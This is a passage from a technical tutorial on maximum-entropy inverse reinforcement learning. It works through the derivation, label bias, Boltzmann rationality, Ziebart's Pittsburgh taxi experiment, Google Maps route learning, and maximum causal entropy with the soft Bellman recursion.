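So ln P(τ) equals θ · f(τ) plus a constant that is the same for every path. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′)) over all paths τ′

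The *partition function* Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all possible trajectories. Dividing each exponentiated reward by Z(θ) gives that trajectory's probability. The solution is unique because entropy is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions has higher entropy than the two have on average.

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ · f(τ) as the path's reward, although the derivation began without a reward. Osa and colleagues point out that the reward is linear in the features because the constraint is on the features' averages.

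For the three routes, let x = exp(θ). The routes then have weights 1, x and x², and the expected number of turns is

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 0.5

This rearranges to 3x² + x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x = 0.434, so θ is −0.834. Dividing the three weights by their sum, 1.623, gives the probabilities 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Each extra turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.434.

The ratio of two paths' probabilities depends only on the difference between their rewards, so paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities. If a driver with two routes takes the main road on nineteen mornings out of twenty, the main road's reward is higher by ln 19, or about 2.9. If the driver takes each route on ten mornings, the difference is zero. Ng and Russell's inequality does not distinguish between these two cases.

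The scale of θ now matters too, because doubling every weight makes the driver more consistent. With θ at −1.668, the driver would take the route with no turns on 82 per cent of trips instead of 62.

### Fitting the weights

We can reach the same θ by asking which weights make the recorded trips most probable. Taking the logarithm of P(τ) and averaging over the demonstrations gives the average log-likelihood:

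ℓ(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z(θ) with respect to θ is the average of f(τ) under the model, because differentiating each exponential brings down a factor of f(τ). The gradient is therefore

∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or observed feature counts minus expected feature counts. It is zero exactly when the model's feature expectations match the demonstrations. Maximising likelihood and maximising entropy therefore give the same distribution, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to it.

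Differentiating once more gives minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts, or minus their variance if there is only one feature. A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood is *concave*, meaning it never curves upwards. Ziebart and colleagues' paper calls the function "convex" when the dynamics are deterministic, but that describes the negative of the log-likelihood. Because every local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum, a computer can start from any weights and move in the direction of the gradient. The table shows two such steps for the three routes, with each step equal to the gradient, and then the final answer.

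| θ | P(0 turns) | P(1 turn) | P(2 turns) | Expected turns | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| −0.500 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| −0.680 | 0.567 | 0.287 | 0.146 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| −0.834 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.50 | 0 |

Maximum margin planning makes a similar adjustment, but it compares the demonstration with a single planned path, whereas the maximum-entropy gradient uses an average over all paths. An occasional detour therefore changes the average and the weights only slightly. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the method with the same likelihood and gradient.

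Real averages come from a limited number of trips. A driver who happened to make no turns in ten trips would have an observed average of zero. Making θ more negative would then always raise the likelihood, so no finite θ would maximise it. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire that addresses this problem. If we require the model to match each average only to within some tolerance, the solution maximises the likelihood minus a penalty on the absolute value of each weight. In the three-route example, a tolerance of 0.1 lets the expected number of turns rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and θ moves closer to zero, from −0.834 to −0.640.

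With three routes, Z(θ) has three terms. In a city, the number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming to compute the expected counts without listing every path.

### Label bias and the case for whole paths

In the derivation, every complete path competes with every other for probability. Two earlier methods, by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir and by Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári (both 2007), assigned probabilities to the actions in each state instead:

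P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This model's predictions can differ from those of the maximum-entropy distribution over paths, although it resembles the same idea applied one decision at a time.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrated this with three paths from A to B that have the same reward. At A, the driver takes either path 3 or a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. The maximum-entropy formula gives each path a probability of one third. In the action-based model, the two choices at A are equally good, so each has a probability of one half. The two choices at the fork are also equally likely, so paths 1 and 2 have a probability of one quarter each. On the return trip from B to A, the junctions come in a different order, so the action-based probabilities change even though the rewards do not.

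The action-based model can even give the highest probability to a path that is not the best. Suppose we lower the reward of path 3 by 0.5. The action-based model then gives path 3 a probability of 38 per cent and the two better paths 31 per cent each. The maximum-entropy formula gives path 3 a probability of 23 per cent and the others 38 per cent each. An observer who fits the action-based model to real trips may therefore mistake an effect of the junction layout for a preference.

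This problem is called *label bias*. The name comes from programs that label sequences, for example by marking each word in a sentence as a noun or a verb. John Lafferty, Andrew McCallum and Fernando Pereira described it in 2001. *Separate Training for Conditional Random Fields Using Co-occurrence Rate Factorization* (2010) explains that probabilities that add up to 1 at each step favour states with few exits. If a state has only one exit, the next step has probability 1 however badly it fits the evidence. Lafferty and colleagues solved the problem by normalising over whole sequences, as Ziebart and colleagues later did with paths.

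This was the original argument for reasoning over whole paths in inverse reinforcement learning, but a model of single decisions can also avoid label bias if it takes every complete continuation into account. The bias arises because Q* scores an action by its best continuation, regardless of how many others there are. Suppose we instead weight each action by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that begin with it. If every path has a reward of zero, the road to the fork has a weight of 2 and path 3 has a weight of 1. The driver then takes the road to the fork two-thirds of the time, and each path again has a probability of one third.

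Whether one third each is always the right answer is also debatable. Suppose paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small traffic island the car passes. Most people would count them as one route and expect about half the drivers to take path 3, as the action-based model predicts, but the maximum-entropy formula gives the near-identical pair two-thirds of the probability. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses a new colour should not make more people travel by bus.

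Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives an example with eleven equally good replies from a language model, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The exponential formula gives the ten paraphrases about 91 per cent of the total probability. The nested logit model from economics addresses this by grouping similar options and modelling the choice of a group separately from the choice within it. For road networks, the suitability of the exponential formula depends largely on whether the paths on the map are distinct options to the driver. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) argues that the task should determine whether a learner reproduces the optimal policy or the distribution over paths.

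### Two ways to read the formula

The formula can describe what an observer knows or how a driver behaves. On the first reading, which follows Jaynes, the observer knows the average feature counts and commits to nothing else, so the driver may have chosen routes by habit, by careful planning or by tossing a coin. The observer still assumes that the listed features are the relevant ones and that the observed averages are reliable.

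This reading also needs a starting distribution, because the answer depends on what we count as a path. Before any data is used, the formula gives every path on the list the same probability, so splitting one route into two near-copies changes the predictions. When outcomes are random, the starting distribution is different. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the fitted model as the distribution that matches the features while staying as close as possible to the one produced by the dynamics alone.

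On the second reading, the formula describes a person who usually chooses well but makes mistakes, and who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories and write its probability as

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Σ exp(β r(τ′))

where r is the reward and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0, the person chooses completely at random. As β grows, the probability of anything other than the best trajectory falls towards zero. Researchers call this model *Boltzmann rationality*, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, because the same formula gives the probabilities of a physical system's energy states.

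Jeon and colleagues also connected the two readings, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose all we know about a person is that their average reward falls short of the best possible by ε. The maximum-entropy distribution with that average is given by the Boltzmann formula, and a larger ε gives a smaller β.

In the three-route example, suppose each turn lowers the driver's reward by 1. The best route then has a reward of 0 and the driver averages −0.5, so ε is 0.5 and β is 0.834. If each turn lowers the reward by 2 instead, the same trips give an ε of 1 and a β of 0.417. In both cases, β times the reward lost per turn is 0.834. As Pitis notes, an observer can infer only the product of β and the scale of the reward from choices. A careful driver who mildly dislikes turns and a careless one who strongly dislikes them will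 take the same routes equally often.

The exponential form follows from assuming that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their rewards and do not change when we add other options. If a's reward exceeds b's by some amount, and b's exceeds c's by the same amount, then the odds of a over c are the square of the odds of a over b. Doubling the difference in reward therefore squares the odds. If better options must have better odds, only an exponential does this for every difference. Pitis traces this argument to the psychologist Duncan Luce's work in 1959. The assumption fails for the traffic island and the paraphrases, because adding a near-copy of one option should take probability mostly from that option.

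The exponential formula also follows if the person misjudges each option's reward by a random amount and then takes the one that seems best, provided the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. Independence is hard to believe for whole paths, because two routes that share most of their roads will also share most of the driver's misjudgements. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends looking for alternatives to Boltzmann rationality and notes that marketing researchers widely use models with random errors in the perceived value of each option.

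The behavioural reading has a more serious weakness when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A driver who doesn't plan far ahead may turn into an empty street every morning and join the same queue at the end. Under the Boltzmann formula, mistakes this bad should be rare, so the fitted weights may imply that the driver likes queues. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the same objection to training language models on people's preferences with a fixed β, which treats systematic bias as random noise.

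*Human irrationality* (2021) tested how much harm this does, using simulated people with known biases in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Inferring their rewards with the Boltzmann model was far less accurate than with the correct model of their bias. But knowing the kind of bias, such as short-sightedness, often gave much better results than the Boltzmann model, even when the observer had the bias's strength wrong.

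## The algorithm and the Pittsburgh taxi experiment

Fitting the weights requires averaging the feature counts over every possible path, and a real trip has too many paths to list. On the map of Pittsburgh that Ziebart and colleagues used, each road segment led to about three others, so a trip of 30 segments could follow roughly 200 trillion different sequences. The number of paths is unlimited if drivers can also circle the block.

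But all paths that reach a given junction share the same possible continuations, so a computer can add up the continuations once and reuse the total.

### Adding up the paths

Let Z(s) be the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from state s to the destination. Each path begins with some action a, which leads to a next state s′. Writing r(s, a) for θ · φ(s, a), the reward of that one step, we get

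Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a) over all actions a

The *backward pass* starts by setting Z to 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else, then applies these two equations repeatedly, working outwards. The resulting value at the starting point is the partition function Z(θ). *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), uses this version. In their first paper, Z starts at 1 in every state, which allows a path to end anywhere.

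The probability of each action is the share of Z that belongs to it:

P(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s)

If we multiply these probabilities along a path, the Z in each denominator after the first cancels the Z in the previous numerator. This leaves the exponentiated reward of the whole path divided by Z(θ), which matches the maximum-entropy formula. The action probabilities therefore avoid label bias.

The *forward pass* finds D(s), the expected number of visits to each state. It starts with one visit at the origin and sends visits onwards in proportion to P(a | s). The gradient is then

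observed feature counts − Σ D(s) P(a | s) φ(s, a)

with the sum running over all states and actions. Each sweep handles every road once, so the work grows with the number of roads and sweeps instead of the number of paths. Transport researchers use the same recursion in a model called recursive logit, as Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*.

Loops can make Z infinite. Suppose every junction has three exits and every road has cost c. Each extra road triples the number of paths but multiplies the weight of each by exp(−c), so Z stays finite if c is above ln 3, or about 1.1. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this condition, using the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated rewards. They also saw the problem in practice, when the training error jumped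 suddenly as road costs came close to zero.

### One iteration by hand

Suppose a driver goes from the office O to home H through junctions A and B, on one-way roads. The features of a path are its travel time in minutes and its number of narrow lanes. We start with a weight of −0.693 per minute, so that each extra minute halves a path's relative probability, and a weight of 0 per narrow lane.

| Road | Minutes | Narrow lane | exp(r) | Z(s, a) | P(a \| s) | Expected uses |
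|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O to A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/5 | 0.6 |
| O to B | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/16 | 2/5 | 0.4 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| A to H | 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| B to H | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.8 |

The backward pass begins at home, where Z is 1. The only road out of B has a weight of 1/2, so Z(B) is 1/2. From A, the lane to B contributes 1/2 × 1/2 and the direct road home contributes 1/8, so Z(A) is 3/8. From the office, the road to A contributes 1/2 × 3/8 and the road to B contributes 1/4 × 1/2, so the partition function is 5/16.

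Dividing each road's Z by the total for its junction gives the probability of taking that road. The forward pass sends 0.6 expected visits from O to A and 0.4 to B. Two-thirds of the visits to A continue to B, which brings the total at B to 0.8. Multiplying each road's expected uses by its features and summing over the roads gives an average of 3.2 minutes and 0.4 lanes per trip.

Suppose the driver made ten trips: eight through B alone, one through A and then B, and one through A alone. The trips averaged 3.1 minutes and 0.1 lanes, so the gradient is −0.1 for minutes and −0.3 for the lane. Adding it to the weights gives −0.793 and −0.3, and the probability of using the lane falls from 0.40 to 0.34. If we repeat the two passes until the weights settle, both reach −2.08, so this driver dislikes the lane as much as an extra minute.

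Each destination needs its own backward pass, but θ is the same for all of them. In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues used one random trip at a time and multiplied each cost by a factor that depended on the gradient, instead of adding the gradient to it. Costs that start out positive therefore stay positive.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The drivers' experience ranged from one month to 40 years. To match the GPS readings to roads, a program simulated many vehicles and gave more weight to those that best fitted the readings. It then split the data into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough, but a stop to let out a passenger can look much like a wait at a long red light.

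The researchers discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips because they were too short, too noisy or went round in circles. They trained the models on 20 per cent of the rest, or about 1,850 trips, and tested them on the other 7,403. The network had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. Twenty-two features described each path: the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The same θ applied to every driver.

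To save time and limit loops, Ziebart and colleagues fit the model by comparing each trip only with a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" rather than every possible path. Barnes and colleagues later described the 2008 approach as re-ranking a handful of candidate routes, and pointed out that such a model can never choose a route outside the set.

Each model knew where a test trip began and ended and had to predict the route between them.

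| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. But it beat the best action-level model by only about one percentage point in the share of distance matched and 2.2 points in the share of trips with at least a 90 per cent match, which is about 165 of the 7,403 trips. It beat the fastest-route prediction by 6.4 and 9.9 points on the same measures. It still fell short of a 90 per cent match on 47 per cent of trips.

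The two action-level rows use the same weights. Predicting the lowest-cost route instead of the most probable one removes any label bias from the prediction, but it improved the distance matched by less than half a percentage point. Most of the maximum-entropy model's lead therefore came from something else, such as better weights.

The gap in log probability looks bigger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the action-level model did. However, a model restricted to reasonable routes spreads its probability over fewer paths, and Ziebart and colleagues do not say whether the action-level model had the same advantage.

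None of these measures shows that the model recovered the drivers' motives. Motorways tend to be fast and wide, with few turns, so a model can predict nearly the same routes with quite different weights on speed, lanes and turns. A taxi driver may also be following a passenger's instructions.

In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for each road segment, and trained on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20. The distance matched rose to 82.6 per cent and the share of well-matched trips to 61.0 per cent. Because they changed both the features and the amount of training data, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

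They also compared the model with a simpler one that counted which way drivers had turned at each junction on earlier trips to the same area. When they divided the map into smaller destination areas, the simpler model's accuracy at predicting the next turn fell from 85.8 to 59.3 per cent, because few earlier trips had ended in the same one. The maximum-entropy model, which could learn from trips to any destination, predicted 93.2 per cent of turns correctly.

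### Guessing the destination from part of a trip

The model can also work with an unfinished trip. Suppose a driver has gone from a starting point to the present position and we want to know where the trip will end. For each destination g, the model gives the probability that a driver heading there would begin this way:

exp(reward of the part driven) × Z(here → g) / Z(start → g)

Z(here → g) adds up every way of finishing the trip. The reward of the part already driven is the same for every destination, so it drops out when we compare them. Bayes' rule then gives

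P(g | part driven) ∝ P(g) × Z(here → g) / Z(start → g)

where P(g) is how often the driver goes to g in general. The ratio is large for destinations that the driver has approached efficiently and small for those that now require a detour.

Suppose the driver in the small network goes home on nine trips in ten and to a gym at junction A on the tenth, and we see the car take the road from O to A. With the fitted weights, each minute and each use of the lane divides a path's weight by 8. Z for going home is 1/256 from A and 5/2048 from O, a ratio of 1.6. For the gym, it is 1 from A and 1/8 from O, a ratio of 8. Multiplying these ratios by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.44 and 0.8, so the probability that the driver is going home falls from 90 per cent to 1.44/2.24, or 64 per cent. It falls because the driver usually goes home through B, which makes turning towards A evidence for the gym.

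Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 1,881 trips, without giving the model the fraction of each trip completed so far. After the first tenth of a trip, its predictions were on average 6.7 kilometres from the true destination. The best version of Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes across a grid, was off by 7.7 kilometres. At 60 per cent of the trip, Predestination was slightly better, with an error of 4.5 kilometres against 4.7, but at 90 per cent the maximum-entropy model was better, with 3.3 against 3.7. The errors at 90 per cent are large for a car close to its destination, although taxi drivers go to many more places than most people do, which makes their destinations harder to predict.

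Early in a trip, averaging over the possible destinations worked much better than picking the most probable one, which was off by 11.2 kilometres after the first tenth of the trip.

Ziebart and colleagues learned θ from complete trips with known destinations, then used it to make predictions about incomplete ones. Each prediction requires a sum over all the ways the trip could continue.

### From Pittsburgh to Google Maps

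Barnes and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to the worldwide road network in Google Maps, with 200 million states and 110 million training trips. That is more than 600 times as many road segments and about 60,000 times as many training trips as in the Pittsburgh experiment. Their largest model had 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for individual roads. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

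"Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps" split the world into regions, trained a model for each, and merged road segments that had only one exit. It also introduced Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, an algorithm that uses probabilities accounting for many paths for the first H steps and then follows the single best route. With no limit on H, this is the maximum-entropy method. With H = 1 it is the action-level model, and with H = 0 it is maximum margin planning.

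The best value Barnes and colleagues found was H = 10, which also trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing all the nearby options and only approximating what comes later.

They compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas by how often each one predicted the driver's exact route. A hand-tuned system based on travel time did so for 42.7 per cent of car trips and 44.8 per cent of trips on two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters.

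| Method | Cars, linear reward | Cars, neural network and per-road adjustments | Two-wheelers, neural network and per-road adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Action-level model | 45.2% | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Maximum entropy has lost almost all of the lead it had over the action-level model in Pittsburgh. The two perform equally well with a linear reward, and with the larger reward model each is slightly ahead on one kind of vehicle. The choice of reward matters much more than the choice of method. Replacing the linear reward with the larger one added nearly five points for three of the four methods on car trips, while the new algorithm beat the next best method by only about 0.2 points.

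The final model raised exact matches for cars worldwide from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For two-wheelers, where worldwide data were not available, Barnes and colleagues report a relative gain of 24.1 per cent. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that Google can compute the reward of every road once, store the results and then answer requests with an ordinary fast route search. A learned policy would have to run again for every step of every request.

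Barnes also gives an example of a reward that predicts well without describing a preference. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was almost never closed. Drivers used the road, so the model gave it a large positive reward. The reward compensated for the error in the map; drivers had no particular liking for the road. A reward for one specific road also cannot help predict the use of a road that has not been built, and models trained in one region did worse in others.

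Later systems use parts of the method. *GTG* (2025), which generates artificial trips through cities, starts from the maximum-entropy gradient but replaces the average over all paths with a single shortest path, much as maximum margin planning does. *GenMRP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now running in the Chinese navigation app Amap that learns a personalised cost for each road from about 600,000 route requests. During training it applies the exponential formula to a set of routes generated in advance, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their reasonably good paths. The Google work remains the usual example of the method at scale, and the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the large applications.

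### When drivers follow the app

Taxi drivers in 2008 mostly chose their own routes, but many drivers now follow the route their phone recommends. In *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), who also work on Amap, report that over 95 per cent of navigation users follow the top-ranked route. A model trained on these users' trips partly learns the app's earlier recommendations, and its recommendations then influence later trips.

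Wang and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that if many people keep driving a recommended route for a long time, it must satisfy them. But people may keep to a route because they have never tried another.

Zhao and colleagues instead define each preference explicitly, for example as the lowest toll with at most 5 per cent more time and distance. They tested their approach for three days in Beijing and Shanghai against a system trained to give the top rank to the route each user had driven. The share of users who left the recommended route fell from 36.1 to 35.3 per cent in Beijing and from 38.9 to 38.2 per cent in Shanghai. These shares are hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent figure unless many people start on the recommended route and leave it later. The test also does not show that Zhao and colleagues escaped the feedback loop, because their system chose routes by a predicted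 deviation rate learned from past trips.

The same concern applies to Google's results, since Barnes and colleagues used trips recorded while Google Maps was giving directions. Tran and colleagues list this as a limit of the study because routes chosen by a platform may not reveal what the population prefers. Predicting how drivers respond to a new toll or a closed road would be a stronger test, because the recorded trips do not include those choices. Tran and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well learned rewards predict responses to real changes of this kind.

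## Random outcomes and causal entropy

In the taxi experiment, a driver who chose to turn left always ended up in the street on the left. In many other tasks, the result of an action depends partly on chance. A gust can push a helicopter sideways, and an old bus engine may fail within a month. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper included a formula for such cases, but it makes risky actions look far too attractive. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced it with a method that separates a person's choices from chance outcomes.

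### How the 2008 formula treats luck

The 2008 derivation begins by imagining that chance has already fixed the outcome of every action. The problem is then deterministic, so the exponential formula applies, with a partition function for that particular set of outcomes. The exact distribution over paths is an average over all possible sets of outcomes, which is usually far too much to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every set of outcomes. Their approximation multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its outcomes:

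P(τ) ≈ exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ) × Π P(s′ | s, a)

where Π stands for the product over all the steps of τ.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a gamble gives +3 or −3 with equal probability. The safe action has a weight of e⁰, or 1. The gamble has a weight of ½e³ + ½e⁻³, or about 10.07, so the formula gives it a probability of 10.07/11.07, or about 91 per cent. But both actions have an average reward of 0, so an agent who cannot foresee the outcome and cares only about average reward should be indifferent between them.

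The assumption about the partition function is badly wrong here, because the partition function is 21.1 if the gamble will win and 1.05 if it will lose. Without that assumption, the gamble would have a probability of 50 per cent, but only because the example is symmetrical. The exact distribution describes an agent who knows the outcome in advance and gambles 95 per cent of the time before a win and 5 per cent of the time before a loss.

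The approximate formula treats the gamble as if it were worth a guaranteed 2.31, which is the logarithm of 10.07. Ziebart and colleagues describe this as an agent "paying" minus the logarithm of the next state's probability to choose that state. A win has a probability of one half, so choosing it takes 0.69 from the 3 and leaves 2.31. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, calls such values optimistic, because one very good outcome can outweigh terrible ones that are just as likely.

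Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A safe path reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps. A shortcut reaches it in one step half the time, and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The shortcut's average reward is −49.5, but the formula gives it a value of 1 − 0.69, or 0.31. An agent would therefore take the shortcut if it discounted the future so heavily that reaching the goal a step later was worth less than 0.31. Changing the −100 to −1,000 would make no difference, because the exponential of either number is practically zero.

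These errors also distort the inferred objective. Suppose the gamble pays money and θ is the weight the person puts on money. Under the 2008 formula, the probability of gambling is above one half for every θ except zero. Someone who takes fair gambles half the time would therefore seem not to care about money, and no θ fits someone who takes them less often.

### Entropy of the choices alone

*Causal entropy* is the uncertainty of actions when each is chosen knowing only what has happened so far. In a Markov decision process, the present state contains everything relevant about the past, so the causal entropy is

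H = −average of [ln P(a₀ | s₀) + ln P(a₁ | s₁) + …]

The average is over the trajectories that the policy and the dynamics produce together. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey took causal entropy from research on communication channels with feedback.

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole paths equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the random outcomes. Osa and colleagues call the entropy of the outcomes "bonus entropy", because an action gets it just by having unpredictable results. Suppose a person can either gamble or decline, the gamble has two equally likely results, and no outcome has any reward. Causal entropy is highest when the person gambles half the time. Path entropy is highest when the person gambles two-thirds of the time, because all three paths are then equally likely.

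The other possibility is to measure the uncertainty of the actions given all the states, including later ones, but a later state can reveal an earlier choice. Once we know that the person won or lost, we know that they gambled, so this measure is zero no matter how undecided they were.

The 2008 formula multiplies by the outcome probabilities, so when all rewards are zero it does not favour an action just because its outcomes are random. But it can change the odds of those outcomes. In the gamble between +3 and −3, it makes a win 99.8 per cent likely once the person has gambled, which no policy could achieve with a fair coin. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey kept the dynamics fixed and looked for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature expectations.

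### The soft Bellman recursion

We can find this policy with Lagrange multipliers, as in the deterministic case. The multipliers θ again act as reward weights. For a given θ, the policy has to maximise the causal entropy plus the expected reward, which is the average over trajectories of

[r(s₀, a₀) − ln P(a₀ | s₀)] + [r(s₁, a₁) − ln P(a₁ | s₁)] + …

The term −ln P(a | s) is a bonus for taking an unlikely action. We work backwards from the end of the task. Let V(s′) be the highest average total achievable from state s′ onwards, including the bonuses. Taking action a in state s is then worth

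Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The policy in state s has to maximise Σ P(a | s) [Q(s, a) − ln P(a | s)], with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

Q(s, a) − ln P(a | s) − 1 + η = 0

where η is the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an action is therefore proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and substituting this back gives

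V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These equations are the *soft Bellman recursion*. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum gives Bellman's equation for optimal behaviour. The soft version is close to the maximum when one action is much better than the rest. For two actions with values of 10 and 0, V is only 0.00005 above 10.

For the gamble, Q is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−3), which is 0, the same as for the safe action. V is ln 2, or 0.69, and each action has probability exp(0 − 0.69), or one half. The table shows how the two methods treat other gambles against a safe payment of zero.

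| Gamble at equal odds | Average reward | Probability, 2008 formula | Probability, causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 or −0.3 | 0 | 51% | 50% |
| +3 or −3 | 0 | 91% | 50% |
| +3 or −5 | −1 | 91% | 27% |

The 2008 formula is nearly right when the stakes are small, which is what Ziebart and colleagues assumed. With causal entropy, the choice between a fair gamble and nothing has the same probabilities for every θ, so the observer has to use other choices to learn how much the person values money.

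The algorithm's forward pass and gradient stay the same, and only the backward pass changes. V is the logarithm of the partition function Z that the taxi algorithm computed for each state. Where an action can lead to several states, the 2008 backward pass averages Z over them and the 2010 version averages ln Z. In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues called their first treatment approximate and proposed another recursion, but the formula they printed has Z where the 2010 version has ln Z.

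With few demonstrations, luck can still make the observed average impossible to match. Suppose someone gambles four times and wins three, for an average of +1.5. Every policy has an expected result of zero, so no θ can match the demonstrations. We can avoid this by recording which choices the person made and computing their expected results from the known odds. Gleave and Toyer similarly note that matching features is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the choices only if the outcomes in the demonstrations follow the true dynamics, which is a reasonable approximation when there is plenty of data.

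### When each action has one result

If each action leads to a single next state, the average of V over next states is V(s′). Then exp(Q(s, a)) equals exp(r(s, a)) × exp(V(s′)), which is the recursion from the taxi experiment with Z written as exp(V). The values of V cancel along a path as the values of Z did, which gives the 2008 formula for deterministic problems. The Pittsburgh results therefore do not depend on which kind of entropy we maximise.

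When outcomes are random, the values of V no longer cancel. Define the luck in a trajectory as the total amount by which V in each new state exceeded its average over the states that might have followed. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by those of the outcomes gives

P(τ) = Π P(s′ | s, a) × exp(θ · f(τ) − luck(τ) − V(s₀))

A winning gamble has a reward of 3 and luck of 3, so its reward does not make it more probable. Its probability is ½ × exp(−0.69), or one quarter. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects a published formula for the solution with random outcomes, which uses only the rewards where it should use soft Q-values.

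The policy chooses one action at a time, like the action-based models of 2007. It avoids their label bias because V, like Z, includes every continuation, so each choice depends on the whole remaining task.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 review by Pranjal Rawat and the economist John Rust, adds that the earlier models were inconsistent. In those models, a person chooses somewhat randomly now but values each action as if all later choices will be perfect. With soft values, the person's later choices are as variable as the present one.

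### A guarantee about prediction

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that, among all predictors, the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case average *log loss*, where the worst case covers every way of behaving that has the observed feature expectations. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the action the person actually took. It is zero if the observer was certain of the correct action, and infinite if the person does something the observer considered impossible. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid had proved a similar result in 2003 for predictions that do not involve a sequence of revealed outcomes.

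The recursion provides a short proof. Since −ln P(a | s) equals V(s) − Q(s, a), the average loss over a task is the average sum of these differences. Each Q contains the average V of the next state, which cancels the V of the following step. What remains is

average log loss = V(s₀) − θ · f̃

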